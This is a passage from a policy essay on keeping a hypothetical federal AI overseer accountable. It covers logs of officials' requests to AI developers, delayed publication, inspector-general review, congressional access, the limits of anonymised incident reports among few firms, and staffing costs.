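*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for developers' own decisions. A developer could keep the content of a decision record secret but never its existence, and would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything withheld from the public summary. The same rule would suit officials, except when a request reveals a flaw. An entry such as "Asked the developer to switch off file uploads" would show an attacker where to look, so it should stay secret until the flaw is repaired.

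| Material | When it becomes safe to publish | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch plans | At launch | Release at launch, or after a year if the developer cancels |
| Training methods | When rivals know them | Review every few years |
| Security flaws | After repair | Release after repair; outside consent to wait more than a year |
| Instructions for mass-casualty weapons | Perhaps never | No automatic release |
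| Fact, date and legal basis of an official's request | Usually at once | Release within a year, unless it reveals an unrepaired flaw |

The last row is the most useful for catching misuse of power and the least useful to a spy. An overseer that kept both kinds of material in one file would end up protecting all of it as strictly as a recipe for a virus.

### Three abuses

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI overseer with 100 staff who supervise five developers. Officials and the developer must each log every request within two days. The overseer publishes the date and legal basis of each request after a year. An inspector general can read everything. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, the overseer reports the number of requests to the leaders of both parties on two congressional committees, who may read the log entries in a secure room.

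In February 2028 an official calls a developer and suggests that it stop serving a group that campaigns against government surveillance. She also mentions that her office is reviewing the developer's next model. The developer closes the group's account and tells the group only that it broke the terms of service.

If either side logs the call, the inspector general can read about it within days. Because there are so few developers, she could examine every request to drop a customer, while a bank regulator's inspector general would have to take a sample. She could also ask the developer for its records of how the group used the model. Developers often keep detailed logs, so she might be able to tell whether the misuse the official alleged took place. This would intrude on the group's privacy, so she should probably see only the activity the official cited.

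The committee leaders would hear of the request by mid-April 2028. Opposition leaders would have good reason to object if the group was on their side. If both parties disliked the group, the leaders might do nothing, and the group would have to wait until February 2029 to read that an official had asked a developer to drop a customer. The entry would omit the group's name to protect its privacy, so the overseer should have to send the group a copy. The group would then still have about a year to sue, even under a two-year time limit.

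All this fails if neither side logs the call. The developer wants its next model approved, and the official won't incriminate herself.

The second case concerns leniency. In June 2028 an examiner discovers that a developer with friends in the government left an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, open to theft for three weeks. Her superior reclassifies the finding as minor, and the overseer asks the developer for nothing.

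A log of requests would be empty, and publication a year later would reveal nothing. The superior could even give a respectable reason for silence, since disclosing the flaw might help a thief. But if the log also covered internal decisions, it would show that he had weakened the finding. Congress could then require the inspector general to review every serious finding that a superior downgrades, much as the law already requires a review after a costly bank failure. With five developers, there might be only a few dozen such reviews a year.

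Reviewing even one case could take a lot of technical skill. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators who studied the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was too much material for the available people to review themselves. An inspector general with a staff of accountants and lawyers would struggle to judge whether a security gap that exposed a model's weights was "minor".

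A second authority with its own copy of the incident report would make the failure harder to hide. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe may owe similar reports to all three, and one official friendly to the developer couldn't suppress them all. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Each extra copy gives hackers another target, but the duplication is worth some risk.

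Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's own, even if the federal rule sends nothing to California. A developer could then comply by reporting only to the federal government. That would spare companies paperwork, but it could leave a single federal official in control of the only report.

Outside evaluators might also expose the failure, but a developer unhappy with their findings can hire someone else next time. SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

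In the third case, new leaders take over the overseer in February 2029. They find 300 supervisory files on the five developers and publish 12 of them a week before one developer sells shares to the public. All 12 describe security lapses at that developer, whose chief executive supported the other party.

Tamper-evident records would make this worse, because they would prove that the damaging files were genuine. They would also show that 288 other files existed, but that would do little to help a company whose share sale had just collapsed. A rule that all files of one kind must be released together would prevent the abuse better, because the new leaders would also have to publish files on companies they liked.

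If an early release is still necessary, for instance to warn customers about a dangerous model, the overseer should have to give the developer a few days' notice. Under a 1987 executive order, federal agencies generally notify a company before releasing its confidential business information in response to a FOIA request, and the company can ask a court to block the release. If that right also covered releases an agency makes on its own initiative, a judge could decide whether the 12 files were released to warn the public or to attack the developer. In a real emergency, the overseer could publish first and defend the release in court afterwards.

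The inspector general could report on the selection, but only after the damage was done, and the president could dismiss her for it. Opposition members of Congress who had read the other 288 files could at least tell voters that the 12 selected files were unrepresentative. But a hostile committee majority might also publish its own selection, and no court could stop it.

| Check | Who learns | How soon | What might leak | Who can disable it |
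| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs kept by both sides | The inspector general | Two days, or at her next audit | Names of customers and officials | The official and the developer together, by omitting the same call |
| Dated release | The public | One year | Hints about flaws, if officials word entries carelessly | Congress; the overseer, if it controls extensions |
| Inspector general | The overseer's head and Congress | Months | Anything her staff may read | The president, by dismissing her or leaving the post empty |
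| Leaders of both parties | At least two members on each committee | Up to three and a half months | The entries they read | The overseer, by sending false figures; Congress, by repeal |
| Notice before early release | The developer and a judge | Days | Little | The overseer, by claiming an emergency |

### Too few developers for anonymity

California and New York both rely on anonymised reports, which suit an industry with thousands of firms. In an industry with only five, readers will often be able to guess which firm a report describes.

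Suppose a yearly report lists one serious incident among five developers without naming the company responsible. If investors expect that company to lose 10% of its value and suspect all five equally, they will value each about 2% lower. The other four then have a strong reason to announce that they had no incident. SB 53 makes such a denial fairly believable because it forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Once all four have denied it, everyone can identify the fifth.

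Developers can also work out another developer's incident count from the combined total. If only three developers had to report, any two could subtract their own incidents from the total to get the third's.

Statistical agencies sometimes protect people in small groups by adding random noise to published figures. Hiding whether one incident happened requires noise about as large as one incident. With a common method, the typical error would be about 1.4 incidents. An error of that size hardly affects a count of 400 letters to banks, but it is 35% of a count of four AI incidents, which would make the published number nearly useless.

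So anonymity would leave readers without details and would probably not protect the developer for long. Naming the company after it has repaired the flaw would be more honest. But a developer that expects publicity may persuade itself that an incident falls just outside the legal definition. Banks avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window even when they won't be named for two years. A developer can't lawfully opt out of reporting the way a bank can decline to borrow, but it is usually the first to decide whether there is anything to report. Evaluators inside the company could check those decisions.

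Quarterly counts of officials' requests pose fewer problems because they are mainly evidence about the overseer. The public could see the total across all developers, and the committee leaders could see the count for each developer.

### What each combination would cost

None of these checks is expensive compared with the industry it would protect. For an overseer with 100 staff, logging might take 5% of staff time, equal to five full-time jobs. Preparing releases might take three more people, the inspector general's unit eight, and access for the committee leaders two. These figures are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison.

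| Combination | Dropped customer | Buried security failure | Selective release | Extra jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs only | Evidence exists, but perhaps nobody reads it | Recorded only if the log covers internal decisions | No protection | 5 |
| Logs and dated release | Customer learns after a year if the entry is honest | Hidden while the flaw is secret | Prevented if the overseer can't publish early | 8 |
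| Logs and an inspector general | Likely to come out while she keeps her job | Likely to come out if she has technical staff | Reported too late | 13 |
| Logs, dated release and an inspector general | Two chances of discovery | Likely to come out if she has technical staff | Mostly prevented | 16 |
| All of these, with access for both parties' leaders | Opposition may learn within months | Opposition can ask questions if the report includes downgraded findings | Opposition can describe the unpublished files | 18 |

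At $300,000 a job, the full set of checks would cost $5.4 million a year, or about $1.1 million for each of five developers if they funded it through fees. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing over eleven months. Hiring eight people who understand AI security and will work for an inspector general would be harder than raising the money.

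Logs, dated release and an inspector general together give the best results for the resources used. Adding dated release to an inspector general takes three staff positions, and it lets the dropped customer learn the truth even if a president dismisses the inspector general. Leaving out the inspector general would not be worth the saving, because nobody independent would check whether the published entries were complete.

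Every reader also adds to the risk of a leak. If each person who can read the most dangerous technical material had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 100 supervisors would be 39%. Giving the inspector general's eight staff the same access would raise it to 42%, and adding all 535 voting members of Congress would raise it to 96%. People aren't all equally likely to leak, but the comparison supports letting many people read the log and very few read the annexes, which even most of the supervisors should not see.

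The committee leaders could usually do their work from the log entries alone. If they suspected that an official had invented a biological risk to justify dropping a customer, they could ask the inspector general to read the annex and tell them whether it supported the entry. If the inspector general's post was vacant, the statute could pass that duty to the GAO, whose head the president can't dismiss, until the Senate confirmed a successor.
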